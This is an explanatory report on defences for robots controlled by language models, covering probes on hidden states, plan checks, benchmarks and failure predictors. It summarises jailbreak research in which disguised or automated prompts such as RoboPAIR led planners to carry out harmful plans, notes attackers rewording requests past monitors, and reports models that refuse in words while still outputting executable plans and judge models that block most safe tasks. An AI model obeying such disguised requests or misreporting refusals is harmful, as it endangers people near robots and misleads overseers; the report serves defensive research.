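# Layered defences for robots that take instructions in language: steering the model, checking the plan and limiting the motion

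## How language-driven robots work and where a defence can act

A language-conditioned robot takes typed or spoken instructions in ordinary language. A large model interprets them, and motors carry out the result. Older robots work from structured goals, sensor readings and a fixed set of commands, which leaves little to misread or twist. A robot with a language model in its control loop also takes in free-form requests, signs and labels in the room, stored memories and messages from other machines. Liu, Guo and colleagues conclude in *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) that an attacker who can change what the model reads may not need to touch the motor controller.

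Engineers use "safety" for accidents and random faults and "security" for deliberate attacks, but in a robot both often have the same result. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a laser-based distance sensor, in which a hostile laser pulse and an unlucky reflection can cause the same failure. A defence therefore has to handle both malicious requests and honest ones that the model misinterprets and turns into something dangerous.

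### From a request to a plan

A household robot might be asked to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on. The wording is harmless, but if the fork is metal, this may cause sparks and a fire.

Many robots would pass this request to a planner, a language or vision-language model that turns an instruction into a list of named actions for other software to run. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (Huang, V B and colleagues, 2026) divides such a robot into four parts. A planning module breaks the request into steps, a translation module converts the steps into commands that the hardware accepts, and an execution module (the motors and grippers) performs them. A feedback loop reports the outcome to the planner, which can correct the remaining steps.

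In the household simulator that Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) built for *SafeAgentBench*, the planner receives the request, the types of object in the scene, a list of 17 permitted actions, one camera image from the robot's viewpoint and the properties of the objects in view. For the fork request, it might return this plan: find fork, pick up fork, find microwave, open microwave, put fork in microwave, close microwave, turn on microwave. A conventional program, the controller, tests whether each action is feasible, for instance whether the object is within reach, and then expands it into low-level commands. Putting a fork in a microwave is feasible, so it passes this test.

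On other robots the plan is a series of function calls. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a planner that calls functions such as "goto" with the name of a destination, and gets back "true" if the robot arrives. The names come from a scene description, the robot's stored record of the objects, places and people around it. In this paper the scene description is a graph whose points represent objects and regions the robot can cross. Its links record which regions connect and from where the robot can reach each object. In both designs the whole plan, or at least its next few steps, is written out before the robot moves.

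### Tokens, layers and hidden states

Some defences act earlier still, inside the language model. The model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every token's list using information from earlier tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called its hidden state.

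Information in these models runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so only the last token's hidden state can draw on the whole request. Researchers therefore tend to examine that state to learn how a model has interpreted the request. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes it as *h*<sub>L</sub>(*x*), a list of *d* numbers for the instruction *x* at layer *L*. The number of layers varies between models, and larger models do not always have more, so "layer 20" means little without the name of the model. In the open Qwen2.5 family, the version with 3 billion parameters has 36 layers, the 7-billion version 28 and the 32-billion version 64.

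Representation engineering is the search for directions in hidden states that stand for concepts, in order to read them or change them. A direction is simply another list of *d* numbers. One way to get a direction for danger is to average the hidden states of many dangerous instructions and subtract the average for safe ones:

*v* = mean(*h* for dangerous instructions) − mean(*h* for safe instructions)

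The operator can read a new hidden state *h* by measuring how far it lies along *v*. A probe is a small classifier that does this with weights learned from labelled examples and returns a property such as "dangerous". Steering changes the model's output without retraining by replacing *h* with *h* + α*v* while the model runs, where α sets the strength and sign of the change.

### From a request straight to motion

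A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and an instruction directly into motor commands, without writing out a plan first. *OpenVLA* (2024) introduced the best-documented example, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Its developers built it by training an existing vision-language model on 970,000 recorded robot demonstrations.

Given the fork request, OpenVLA starts from a single camera image of 224 by 224 pixels. Two vision networks cut the image into patches and describe each patch in numbers, and a small network converts the descriptions into the format of word tokens. According to *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), one image yields 256 patch tokens, which the model joins to the tokens of the instruction. The combined sequence runs through a Llama 2 language model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers (*ROCKET*, 2026). For an instruction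 of 20 tokens, the model computes about 36 million hidden-state numbers (276 tokens × 32 layers × 4,096) before the arm moves.

The model's output is also a string of tokens. The developers overwrote the 256 least-used entries in the model's vocabulary so that each now stands for one of 256 steps on a scale of movement. For each dimension, the scale runs from the 1st to the 99th percentile of the movements in the training data. Seven of these tokens make one action: a small shift of the hand, a small rotation and a setting for the gripper. Srivastava and Aqlan (2026), in *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, point out that the model produces the first of them at the position of the prompt's last token. The arm then moves, the camera takes a new picture and the cycle repeats, about six times a second on one consumer graphics card.

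The words "turn on microwave" never appear in this loop as a step that somebody could read and stop. Liu and colleagues note that such a model may expose no explicit scene record, reasoning or plan. Adding a prohibition to the instruction is a poor substitute for a readable plan. When OpenVLA was told not to do a task, it did it anyway in 79% of Srivastava and Aqlan's simulated runs.

VLAs also differ in how they produce motion. *Embodied Operators and Benchmarking* (2026) contrasts OpenVLA with the π family, in which a separate "action expert" added to the vision-language model generates continuous motion. A later version of OpenVLA also replaced action tokens with continuous output. A method that edits action tokens will not work on these designs without changes.

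The table sets out the points along both paths where a defence can act.

| Point in the path | In a planner | In a VLA | What a defence can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and camera image | Words, image, list of permitted actions | Words and image | Block the request before the model acts on it |
| Hidden states | Present at every layer | Present at every layer | Read danger with a probe, or steer the model |
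| Plan | A written list of actions or function calls | None | Compare the plan with safety rules and the scene description |
| Motion command | The controller produces it | The model produces it | Alter or stop a movement that would break a physical limit |

A plan check is software of the third kind that runs outside the planner, including software that compares single actions with the rules and the scene. A physical filter is a controller of the fourth kind. The second row applies only to operators who run the model on their own machines, because only they can reach its hidden states. A model rented over the internet, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o, returns its output, and the rest stays on the provider's servers.

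*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sorts external guards by whether they act at the perception, planning or control stage. A guard at the perception stage can stop a bad request almost at once, but it has the least information about what the robot will do. A guard at the control stage can check the concrete action and its surroundings, but by then the robot may have carried out half the plan.

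### Why a model that refuses is not enough

Developers already train language models to refuse harmful requests, so whether a robot needs other defences depends partly on how well that training works. Ravichandran and colleagues tested it in a planner built on GPT-4o. They took seven harmful behaviours, including finding the worst place for a bomb, blocking an emergency exit and colliding with a person, and rephrased each ten times. They ran the 70 prompts in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 runs for each type of attack.

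In simulation, the planner carried out 1.25% of harmful requests when the researchers worded them plainly, 82.3% when they disguised them with a fixed template, and 92.3% when they used an automated attack called RoboPAIR. In tests with 35 harmful prompts on a real wheeled robot, plain requests never succeeded and RoboPAIR always did. Training had evidently taught the model to recognise a certain kind of wording, so the protection failed when the wording changed. The same paper presents RoboGuard, a plan check that brought the simulated figures below 3%.

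Even the 1.25% figure is favourable, because safety training typically covers bombs and weapons. Results were worse for household dangers. Yin and colleagues gave 300 hazardous household tasks, undisguised, to nine agent designs running on GPT-4. The most cautious design refused 10% of them and six refused none. Replacing GPT-4 with three open models changed the average by less than 3%. These models date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may refuse more often, but better refusals would not solve the whole problem.

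Whether a robot's action is harmful depends on where the robot is. Huang and colleagues use the command "move forward", which is fine in an open room but catastrophic near a cliff or a person, so the words alone cannot distinguish the cases. Feng and colleagues add that a text filter does not check whether an action respects the limits of the joints, the hardware or the surroundings. Drawing on earlier attack research, Huang and colleagues also note that a model may refuse in its reply and still output the executable plan. A filter that checks only the reply will wrongly classify this as a successful refusal.

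Many attacks that succeed as text fail before they cause physical harm, because the object is out of reach, the robot lacks the skill or a collision limit stops the motion. Liu and colleagues list three conditions for an attack through the user's words to cause physical harm: the model has to accept the intent, the planner has to produce a plan that serves it, and the robot has to be able to carry out the plan. Counting every failure to refuse as physical harm therefore overstates the danger.

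### Three classes of hazard

An explicit hazard is a request whose wording shows the harm, such as an instruction to set a curtain alight. This class is closest to what safety training for chatbots covers.

A situational hazard is a harmlessly worded request that is dangerous because of physics or the scene. The fork in the microwave is an example. A defence needs different information for each kind of danger. A model may have learned from text that metal is dangerous in a microwave, and a probe on its hidden states could then detect the hazard. But the model cannot work out from general knowledge whether a person is standing behind the robot when the order to reverse arrives.

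The third class, temporal hazards, arises from the order or duration of actions. The usual example is a robot that leaves the stove on after cooking, even though each step it took, including lighting the burner, was correct.

Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, define the last two classes in a form that software can test. Let *b* be the robot's current belief about its surroundings and *a* the action it is about to take. A situational risk exists if some safety rule matches the pair (*b*, *a*), so the robot needs a check just before it acts. A temporal risk exists if some rule matches *b* alone, and it creates an obligation that the robot has to keep in memory until the task ends. For example, the robot has to remember to turn off a burner even when the burner is out of view, but turning it off too soon would leave the food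 raw.

### What an attacker can reach

Most published attacks assume one of three kinds of access. Attacks on household robots most often assume black-box access, where the attacker can give instructions and watch what the robot does but does not know how it works internally. A grey-box attacker knows more, perhaps which model the robot uses and which functions it can call.

An attacker may instead control part of the scene, which requires being near the robot or at least being able to leave an object where the robot will see it. Liu and colleagues separate two cases that need different remedies. In the first, the camera captures a sign or label correctly, but the model wrongly treats the text as an order. In the second, the attacker corrupts the sensor signal itself. Of the 58 attack studies in their survey, 29 involve corrupted signals.

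The third kind of access is white-box access, which lets an attacker see or change the model's weights, training data or hidden states. Liu and colleagues separately count attackers who reach the robot's network, its credentials or the messages between its software components, because these attackers may bypass the model altogether.

An attacker may know about the defence or get feedback from it, and an attack designed with that information is called adaptive. Results against adaptive attacks are better evidence of how well a defence works than results against attacks prepared in advance. In Wang and colleagues' guardrail benchmark, the attacker can use words and has some knowledge of the robot, but cannot access hidden states or alter the room, so the benchmark's figures don't measure how well a guardrail handles a forged scene.

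### Defence-in-depth

No single point in the path suits every hazard and every attacker. Defence-in-depth therefore uses several different kinds of defence in sequence, so that a harmful instruction has to get past all of them. The probe might miss a disguised request to hit somebody, but the physical filter could still block the movement because it measures only the distance between the arm and the person.

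Adding layers helps only to the extent that they fail on different cases. A shared failure occurs when several layers fail together because they have the same weakness or rely on the same faulty input. Suppose the plan check and the physical filter both take people's positions from one scene description. If that description omits a child who has just walked in, both will allow a movement that could hit the child, and the second layer provides no extra protection.

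The ICML 2026 position paper *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* argues for separate monitoring and intervention layers because a robot has to be safe in several senses. An action can be physically feasible and within limits but wrong for the context, or it can suit the context but go against what the people present want. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) is more cautious, treating runtime guardrails as a last layer that complements safe model design. It also points out that a guard for a robot that can do almost anything may need an equally broad understanding of what is dangerous. A narrower guard will miss some dangers, but one with that breadth is likely to be another large model with its own faults.

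A July 2026 survey of language-conditioned robots combines several defences into one architecture. Its core is representation engineering, which steers the planner's hidden states away from unsafe behaviour. The survey surrounds this core with "dual grounding". Semantic and spatial grounding ties the words of an instruction to a three-dimensional record of the scene, while physical grounding tests whether the robot and the objects present can do what the plan requires. Filters clean the incoming text and images, guards inspect plans and actions before execution, and a fast control loop overrides the slower model when a movement would exceed a physical limit.

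The scheme is attractive and maps the field sensibly, but it is a design drawn from other papers' results. Different teams tested the parts on different models, robots and tasks, mostly in simulation according to the survey, which includes no measurements of the whole system. Only testing can show whether combining the layers adds protection.

### A common test and five measures

Comparing layers requires common tasks and measures. Many experiments on planners use SafeAgentBench, which contains 750 tasks in AI2-THOR, a simulator of household interiors. The most useful part is a set of 600 "detailed" tasks, 300 hazardous and 300 safe, which specify the objects and actions involved. Each has an instruction ("Break the Vase"), a reference plan (find vase, break vase) and usually a condition that software can test at the end (the vase is broken). The hazards cover five types of harm to people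 and five types of harm to property. The two halves are about equally difficult, averaging 5.03 and 5.12 steps, so a robot that completes the safe tasks and refuses the hazardous ones is being cautious rather than incompetent.

GPT-4 drafted the tasks, and the researchers filtered them and checked them by hand. *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* divides the 300 hazardous tasks into 113 explicit and 187 situational ones. Few of them involve temporal hazards, because Yin and colleagues put those in a separate group of 50 longer tasks, such as cooking a potato and turning off the burner within two steps of lighting it. A high score on the 300 tasks is therefore weak evidence that a robot will avoid hazards such as leaving a stove on.

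Another weakness is that the safe and hazardous tasks differ enough in wording for a simple classifier using only word frequencies to label 79.8% of them correctly. A more elaborate method has to beat that figure before its accuracy can count as evidence that it recognises danger.

For the measures, Wang and colleagues' guardrail benchmark offers a set of five that covers protection, usefulness and speed.

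| Measure | Runs that count | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Bypass rate | Harmful attempts | Share in which the defence never intervenes |
| Hazard success rate | Harmful attempts | Share that end in the harmful physical outcome |
| False-positive rate | Safe instructions | Share that the defence wrongly blocks |
| Task completion rate | Safe tasks | Share that the defended robot completes |
| Latency ratio | Runs with and without the defence | Average time per run with the defence, divided by the time without it |

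The share of attacks that get past a defence (the bypass rate) can differ greatly from the share that end in the intended harm (the hazard success rate). With no defence, every attack gets through, yet on average only 47.74% of the attacks in the benchmark ended in the intended harm, because planners make mistakes and simulated robots drop things. The hazard success rate can also be higher than the bypass rate, because a defence may intervene too late or send the planner back for a second plan that is no safer. Under one attack, a guard in the benchmark had a bypass rate of 4.01% and a hazard success rate of 4.35%.

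If a task has a testable end condition, software compares that condition with the final state of the objects. Some harms cannot be checked this way. The AI2-THOR simulator has no "wet" state, for example, so it cannot record that water was poured over an appliance. In such cases, GPT-4o reads the log of actions and judges whether the harm took place.

Task completion also needs a baseline. The undefended robot finished 64.77% of the safe tasks, so a defended robot that finishes 60% has lost about five percentage points, not forty. The latency ratio can also mislead, because a run that the defence cuts short takes less time. One guard scored 0.96, which would suggest that it made the robot faster. A guard that rejected every request on arrival would keep the robot from doing anything, yet it would have an excellent latency ratio and zero bypass and hazard success rates.

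## Reading danger from the model's hidden states

A model can recognise that a task is dangerous and still carry it out. In *Look Before You Jump In* (2026), a benchmark of household hazards, ten of twelve vision-language agents judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky. But when the agents controlled the robot, only two safely refused in more than 70% of runs. The paper's examples of this gap include GPT-6 Astra, so the problem persists in newer models.

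If a model has information about a danger that its plan doesn't account for, a probe may be able to read that information from the hidden states. Other software can then block the request before the planner starts writing the plan. Unlike steering, a probe doesn't change the model's computation.

### Building a probe

The developer runs instructions already labelled safe or unsafe through the language model and saves the last token's hidden state at every layer. The simplest probe uses the difference of means *v* described earlier. It gives a new instruction with hidden state *h* the score *v*·*h*, calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The instruction counts as dangerous if its score is above the midpoint between the average scores of the safe and unsafe examples.

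This method ignores how much the instructions vary within each class. Suppose each hidden state had only two numbers and the training set had six instructions. The hidden states average (2, 2) for the safe instructions and (3, 4) for the dangerous ones, so *v* = (1, 2). The midpoint, (2.5, 3), scores 8.5.

| Label | Hidden state | Score along *v* (dangerous above 8.5) | Logistic probability of danger |
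|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.12 |
| Safe | (2, 2) | 6 | 0.12 |
| Safe | (4, 4) | 12 | 0.12 |
| Dangerous | (1, 2) | 5 | 0.88 |
| Dangerous | (3, 4) | 11 | 0.88 |
| Dangerous | (5, 6) | 17 | 0.88 |

The difference of means wrongly blocks one safe instruction, (4, 4), and misses one dangerous one, (1, 2). Both classes vary widely along a diagonal that has nothing to do with danger, and *v* points partly along that diagonal. A logistic classifier avoids the problem by learning a weight for each number:

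*p* = σ(*w*·*h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>)

Here *p* is the estimated probability that the instruction is dangerous. With *w* = (−4, 4) and *b* = −2, *p* depends only on the difference between the two numbers, and the classifier classifies all six instructions correctly.

Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, and with a few hundred examples a classifier can fit its training set by accident. PRISM, the probe that Wang and colleagues present in *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill*, is a logistic classifier with a standard protection against this. The researchers first rescale each number to a mean of zero and a variance of one. They then choose *w* and *b* to minimise

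(1/*N*) Σ loss(*p*<sub>i</sub>, *y*<sub>i</sub>) + ‖*w*‖² / *C*

where *y*<sub>i</sub> is 1 for an unsafe instruction and 0 for a safe one. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The second term penalises large weights, and the researchers set *C* to 1.

They choose the layer by five-fold cross-validation, which means dividing the data into five parts, training on four, testing on the fifth and repeating until each part has served as the test. They use the layer with the highest average accuracy. For Qwen2.5, this was layer 27 of 36 in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20 of 28 in the 7-billion, 26 of 48 in the 14-billion and 41 of 64 in the 32-billion. They used the same data to choose the layer and to calculate the reported accuracy, so the published figures are probably a little too high.

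The last choice is the threshold τ above which the probe blocks a request. At the default of 0.5, PRISM on the 3-billion-parameter model caught 81.3% of situational hazards and wrongly blocked 13.7% of safe tasks. Lowering τ to 0.35 raised these rates to 85.0% and 15.7%, and lowering it to about 0.03 raised them to 91.4% and 27.3%. The best setting depends on how bad a missed hazard is compared with a needless refusal, and on how often the robot receives harmful requests.

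### Explicit and situational hazards lie in different directions

Wang and colleagues found that a model's hidden states represent explicit hazards, such as arson, and situational ones, such as a fork in the microwave, along partly different directions. They fitted one probe to separate safe tasks from explicit hazards and another to separate safe tasks from situational ones, then measured the angle between the two probes' weight vectors. An angle of 0° would mean that both probes used the same direction, and 90° that their directions had nothing in common. The angles were 75.9°, 74.2°, 71.6° and 71.9° for the four Qwen2.5 models, from smallest to largest. The angles were smaller, at 49° to 68°, when each direction was simply the difference between the mean hidden states for safe and hazardous tasks.

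These angles exaggerate the separation, because two probes trained on different examples of the same hazard would also diverge by chance. To measure this effect on the 3-billion-parameter model, the researchers randomly split the 300 hazardous tasks 200 times into groups of the same sizes as the real ones. The random splits gave an average angle of 60.35° with a standard deviation of 1.58°, and none reached the 76.33° of the real split in that test. The difference is therefore very unlikely to be due to chance, but it is only about 16°, and the researchers did not run the same check on the larger models. Part of the angle may also come from vocabulary, because a hazardous task counts as explicit if it contains one of 25 keywords, such as "break" or "drop".

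The table compares a probe trained only on explicit hazards, PRISM (trained on both kinds of hazard) and a language-model judge, which is the same Qwen2.5 model asked to answer "safe" or "unsafe".

| Qwen2.5 model | Explicit-only probe: situational hazards caught | PRISM: situational hazards caught | PRISM: false positives | Judge: situational hazards caught | Judge: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
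| 3 billion | 19.8% | 81.3% | 13.7% | 86.6% | 27.3% |
| 7 billion | 31.6% | 82.4% | 13.7% | 84.5% | 24.7% |
| 14 billion | 32.6% | 79.1% | 11.7% | 94.1% | 39.0% |
| 32 billion | 31.6% | 81.8% | 12.0% | 95.7% | 37.0% |

The explicit-only probe missed at least two thirds of the situational hazards. This may be partly because its threshold was stricter than PRISM's, as it blocked no safe tasks. A probe trained only on situational hazards transferred better, catching 68% to 85% of explicit ones. A chatbot moderation probe used on a robot is still likely to miss most kitchen accidents.

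PRISM also caught 94% to 97% of explicit hazards, and its overall accuracy was 86.2% to 87.7%. More elaborate classifiers on the same hidden states, including a small neural network, did slightly worse. Evidently the hidden states encode danger almost linearly, and including both kinds of hazard in the training data mattered more than the classifier's complexity.

### Asking the model for a verdict

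The judges caught more hazards than PRISM at its default threshold, but they blocked between a quarter and two fifths of ordinary household tasks. The two largest judges caught the most hazards and also raised the most false alarms.

The comparison changes when PRISM's threshold is lowered so that it blocks the same share of safe tasks as the 3-billion-parameter judge (27.3%). PRISM then caught 91.4% of situational hazards and the judge caught 86.6%, but with only 187 tasks, that gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.16). The probe's clearest advantage is therefore that its score lets the operator choose the trade-off between catching hazards and blocking safe tasks, whereas a judge that answers with one word offers a single setting. The probe is also about twice as fast because it does not generate an answer. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it took 57 milliseconds per instruction and the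 judge took 117.

These judges are 2024 models that were given no examples, and a current model might judge better. The weakness was worst in the smallest judge, SmolLM2 (1.7 billion parameters), which blocked 294 of the 300 safe tasks (98%). A probe on the same model's hidden states blocked 18%. A small model may therefore have usable hidden states even if it cannot give a usable verdict, which matters for robots with limited onboard computing power. Llama Guard 3, a 1-billion-parameter filter made for chat, caught no hazards of either kind.

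The researchers repeated the procedure on two other collections. On SafeText, which concerns everyday physical advice, PRISM reached 92.4% accuracy with 7.6% false positives. On EARBench, a set of robot tasks from seven domains, it reached 82.9% accuracy with 16.6% false positives. The judge blocked 65.7% of the safe items in SafeText and 74.6% in EARBench. The researchers trained and tested a new probe on each collection, so the results show that the procedure can be repeated, but not that a probe trained on one collection works on another.

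### Why an easy benchmark flatters any classifier

A classifier that uses only word frequencies labels 79.8% of the SafeAgentBench tasks correctly. The safe and hazardous tasks were written separately, so their vocabulary differs. The word "break" appears in 34 of the explicit hazards but only one safe task. On explicit hazards, the word-frequency classifier did slightly better than PRISM on the 3-billion-parameter model, catching 94.7% against 93.8%. PRISM did better on situational hazards, catching 81.3% against 70.1%, and had a lower false positive rate, 13.7% against 19.7%. Because word frequencies alone can achieve much of the probe's 86% accuracy, that figure overstates its physical understanding.

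In research on chatbots, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the last layer of seven models to detect malicious requests (*False Sense of Security*). The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the collections used for training, but their accuracy fell to between 0% and 43% on malicious requests from other collections.

To find out what the probes had learned, the researchers used GPT-4o to replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became one about making bread. The probes still classed 63% to 92% of these requests as malicious. Most of the errors disappeared when GPT-4o also rephrased the sentences, so the probes had learned the typical phrasing of malicious requests. They had also learned trigger words, and wrongly flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions with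 alarming vocabulary, such as how to kill a Python process (a running computer program).

### A test without word cues

Wang and colleagues built PJB-2K, a harder test for PRISM. They took 48 household objects and 38 places to put them, and gave each one physical properties. A combination is unsafe only if a property of the object and a property of the place together trigger a mechanism from a written table, such as ignition, a pressure burst or contamination. Every object and every place appears in both safe and unsafe combinations, so neither word alone determines the label. The researchers turned 650 combinations into 10,000 instructions using six sentence patterns and eight closing phrases, which they used for both safe and unsafe instructions.

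The researchers score this test by AUC, the area under the curve that plots hazards caught against false positives as the threshold varies. The AUC equals the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen unsafe instruction higher than a randomly chosen safe one. An AUC of 1 means the probe ranks every unsafe instruction above every safe one, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Method | Random split of the instructions | Object-place pairs held out |
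|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 0.497 | 0.254 |
| Probe trained on labels without physics | 0.735 | 0.398 |
| PRISM (Qwen2.5-3B, layer 25) | 0.905 | 0.718 |

With a random split, the word counter is at chance, as intended, and PRISM scores 0.905. That high score may partly reflect memorisation, because the same pair can appear in both training and testing with only the sentence around it changed. To measure how much memorising pairs could help, the researchers trained another probe on labels they had reassigned without regard to physics, and it still reached 0.735.

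The second column removes that shortcut by keeping every test pair out of the training data. PRISM falls to 0.718, and the other two methods drop below chance because of the balancing. If the held-out pairs for an object are mostly unsafe, the remaining ones are mostly safe, so a classifier that relies on the object's name will lean the wrong way. This affects PRISM too, so the fairest comparison for its 0.718 is the physics-free probe's 0.398. The hidden states therefore contain some information about how objects and places interact.

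PRISM isn't accurate enough to rely on. On a fixed sample of 2,000 instructions, it blocked 34.9% of the safe ones and missed 31.0% of the unsafe ones. Qwen2.5 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters missed only 3% to 13% of the unsafe instructions, but they blocked 71% to 89% of the safe ones. Averaged over the two classes, PRISM was right 67.1% of the time and the judges 54% to 58%. These figures could be somewhat too high or too low. The researchers chose layer 25 using the easier random split, which favours PRISM. The labels come from a table written by hand, and there was no independent panel of people to show how well a human would score.

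The drop from the ordinary benchmark is still large. The harder test is the better guide for a home robot, which will meet combinations that no training set contains.

### The same words in a different room

PRISM receives only the instruction, with no camera image, scene description or record of what the robot has already done. The instruction "turn on the microwave" therefore produces the same hidden state, and the same score, whether the microwave is empty or has a fork in it. More training data cannot fix this, because the probe never receives information about the scene or the robot's earlier actions.

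PRISM catches situational hazards only when the text names everything that matters, such as both the fork and the microwave. In the remaining cases, a harmless instruction becomes dangerous because of the state of the surroundings, and *HomeGuard* (2026) treats these instructions as significantly harder to identify than openly malicious ones. A probe on a vision-language planner could in principle also use the image, but PRISM's results come from text-only models.

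### Reading an instruction inside a long prompt

In a working robot, the planner's software places the instruction inside a functional prompt, a longer text that describes the robot, lists its permitted actions and sets the format of the answer. By the later layers, the last token's hidden state mixes the instruction with the rest of the prompt. This surrounding text is usually harmless, so it can hide a harmful request, and a probe trained with one prompt may fail when the developer changes the prompt.

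Pinpoint, a method that Wang, Yan and colleagues, in *Advancing Embodied Agent Security*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2025, deals with this by separating the instruction from its surroundings. The software marks where the instruction begins and ends, records those positions and removes the marks, so the planner processes its normal input. At a middle layer (the 10th in smaller models, the 17th in larger ones), it performs one extra attention operation. Attention is the step in which each token's list takes in information from other tokens:

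feature = softmax(*QK*ᵀ / √*d*<sub>k</sub> + *M*) *V*

The matrices *Q*, *K* and *V* are three transformations of the hidden states, and *d*<sub>k</sub> is a scaling constant. The softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The mask *M* is 0 for tokens in the instruction and minus infinity for all others, so the others get a weight of zero. A small neural network with about 4 million parameters takes the result for the instruction's last token as input. If it classifies the instruction as malicious, the software stops the planner and returns a fixed refusal.

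The training data were mainly instructions for drones. GPT-4 wrote them in seven categories of risk, including violence, property damage and filming of private places. A Llama model rephrased them, sometimes to hide the intent, and then helped discard those that were no longer harmful. This produced 9,435 instructions, of which 4,875 were dangerous. The researchers added the 750 tasks of SafeAgentBench. They also collected 100 functional prompts and kept some back for testing.

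Across ten open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, Pinpoint averaged 94.58% accuracy with functional prompts that were not in its training data, and 94.77% with familiar ones. With the unfamiliar prompts, it wrongly blocked 6.0% of safe instructions and missed 4.9% of malicious ones. The false positive rate ranged from 4.1% on Qwen2.5-7B to 8.3% on Llama-3.2-1B. Legilimens, an earlier method that reads the last few layers without a mask, fell from 83.4% to 74.5% accuracy when the prompts changed, so the mask evidently prevents this drop, as it was designed to.

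Each check takes about 2 milliseconds. This is not comparable to PRISM's 57 milliseconds, which includes running the language model. When a probe reads the planner's own hidden states, the planner has to run the model anyway.

Pinpoint's higher accuracy does not mean it detects physical danger better than PRISM. More than 90% of its instructions concern drones, and its risk categories are mostly deliberate harm, which probes detect most easily. All three methods in the comparison read the model's internals, and without a word-frequency baseline, nobody can tell how much of the 94.58% accuracy comes from vocabulary.

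In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin (2026), who work at the security company Zenity, tried to make probes more reliable on unfamiliar attacks. They add a short instruction after the user's text, asking the model to classify it, and read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The software then deletes the instruction from the model's memory, so the user's answer does not change. They tested three models on 13 chat collections, each time leaving the test collection out of the training data. The average gain was up to about 4 AUC points on a scale of 100. The probe ranked requests about as well with the meaningless labels "A" and "B" as with "malicious" and "benign", so they do not claim that it reads harmfulness itself. The gain is modest, but the technique adds almost no overhead. PRISM and Pinpoint still need this kind of test on whole collections left out of training.

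Neither of those two monitors has been tested against an attacker who can watch its decisions and keep rewording a request until it passes. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's interpretability team now considers better monitoring of internal activity more urgent, because models do more of their reasoning without writing it down and checks on their written output may catch fewer problems.

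### Predicting failure in vision-language-action models

A VLA's hidden states change with every camera image, so a probe can follow a task as it unfolds. The probes researchers have built for these models predict whether the robot will fail at its task.

*SAFE* (2025) builds on the observation that a failing VLA's hidden states tend to move into the same region whatever the task. The method trains a small network on final-layer hidden states from successful and failed runs, labelled only by outcome. The network scores each moment, and one version adds up the scores as the run goes on. To set the alarm threshold, the developers record the scores of successful runs and set a limit that a new successful run should stay below from start to finish with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds only if the new run resembles the recorded ones.

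Averaged over four combinations of model and simulator, the two versions reached an AUC of 0.81 and 0.82 on tasks from the training set and 0.78 and 0.77 on new tasks. With OpenVLA, the AUC on new tasks was lower, at 0.72 to 0.73. The probe added less than a millisecond per step. However, this AUC uses the highest score in the whole run, so detecting danger after the robot has dropped a pot counts as much as detecting it before.

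In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) count only alarms that come no later than the failure. They used a Gemini model to mark when each failure became apparent in videos of the runs. They trained their probe, VLA-TuG, only on the part of each failed run before that moment, because they reasoned that a probe trained on later images learns what failure looks like once it has happened.

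The measure is the area under the curve of early detections against false alarms, limited to false-alarm rates up to 40% and scaled so that 100 is perfect. A probe that raised early alarms in failed runs only as often as it raised false alarms in successful ones would score 20. On simulated tasks that required a skill absent from the training data, VLA-TuG scored 39.0 and the better version of *SAFE* scored 30.1. On a real robot given an unfamiliar task, the scores were 25.8 and 25.1, so neither gave much warning.

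VLA-TuG's way of setting the threshold may be more useful than its accuracy. The operator states a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of early detections, and the procedure returns either a threshold that meets both with 90% confidence or no threshold. It returned none in four to seven of 14 simulated experiments, depending on the target, so the operator learns before deployment that the probe is not good enough. Where it returned a threshold, both targets held on familiar tasks. On unfamiliar tasks, the limit on false alarms held in 40% to 86% of cases, compared with at most 21% for older methods.

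Both probes need recordings of failures. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) avoids this need by measuring how far the last layer's hidden states are from those produced on the robot's training data, and by checking whether successive batches of planned movements agree where they overlap. This helps when failures are hard to collect, although the robot may still succeed in a scene unlike its training data.

A failure probe can miss danger because a robot can cause harm while succeeding at its task. For example, even a perfect failure probe will raise no alarm when a robot follows an instruction to put a fork in the microwave and turn it on. Failures can also be harmless, as when a robot drops a sponge.

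## Steering a language planner away from harmful plans

Steering changes a planner's hidden states so that the planner refuses a harmful request or writes a safer plan, whereas a probe only reads those states.

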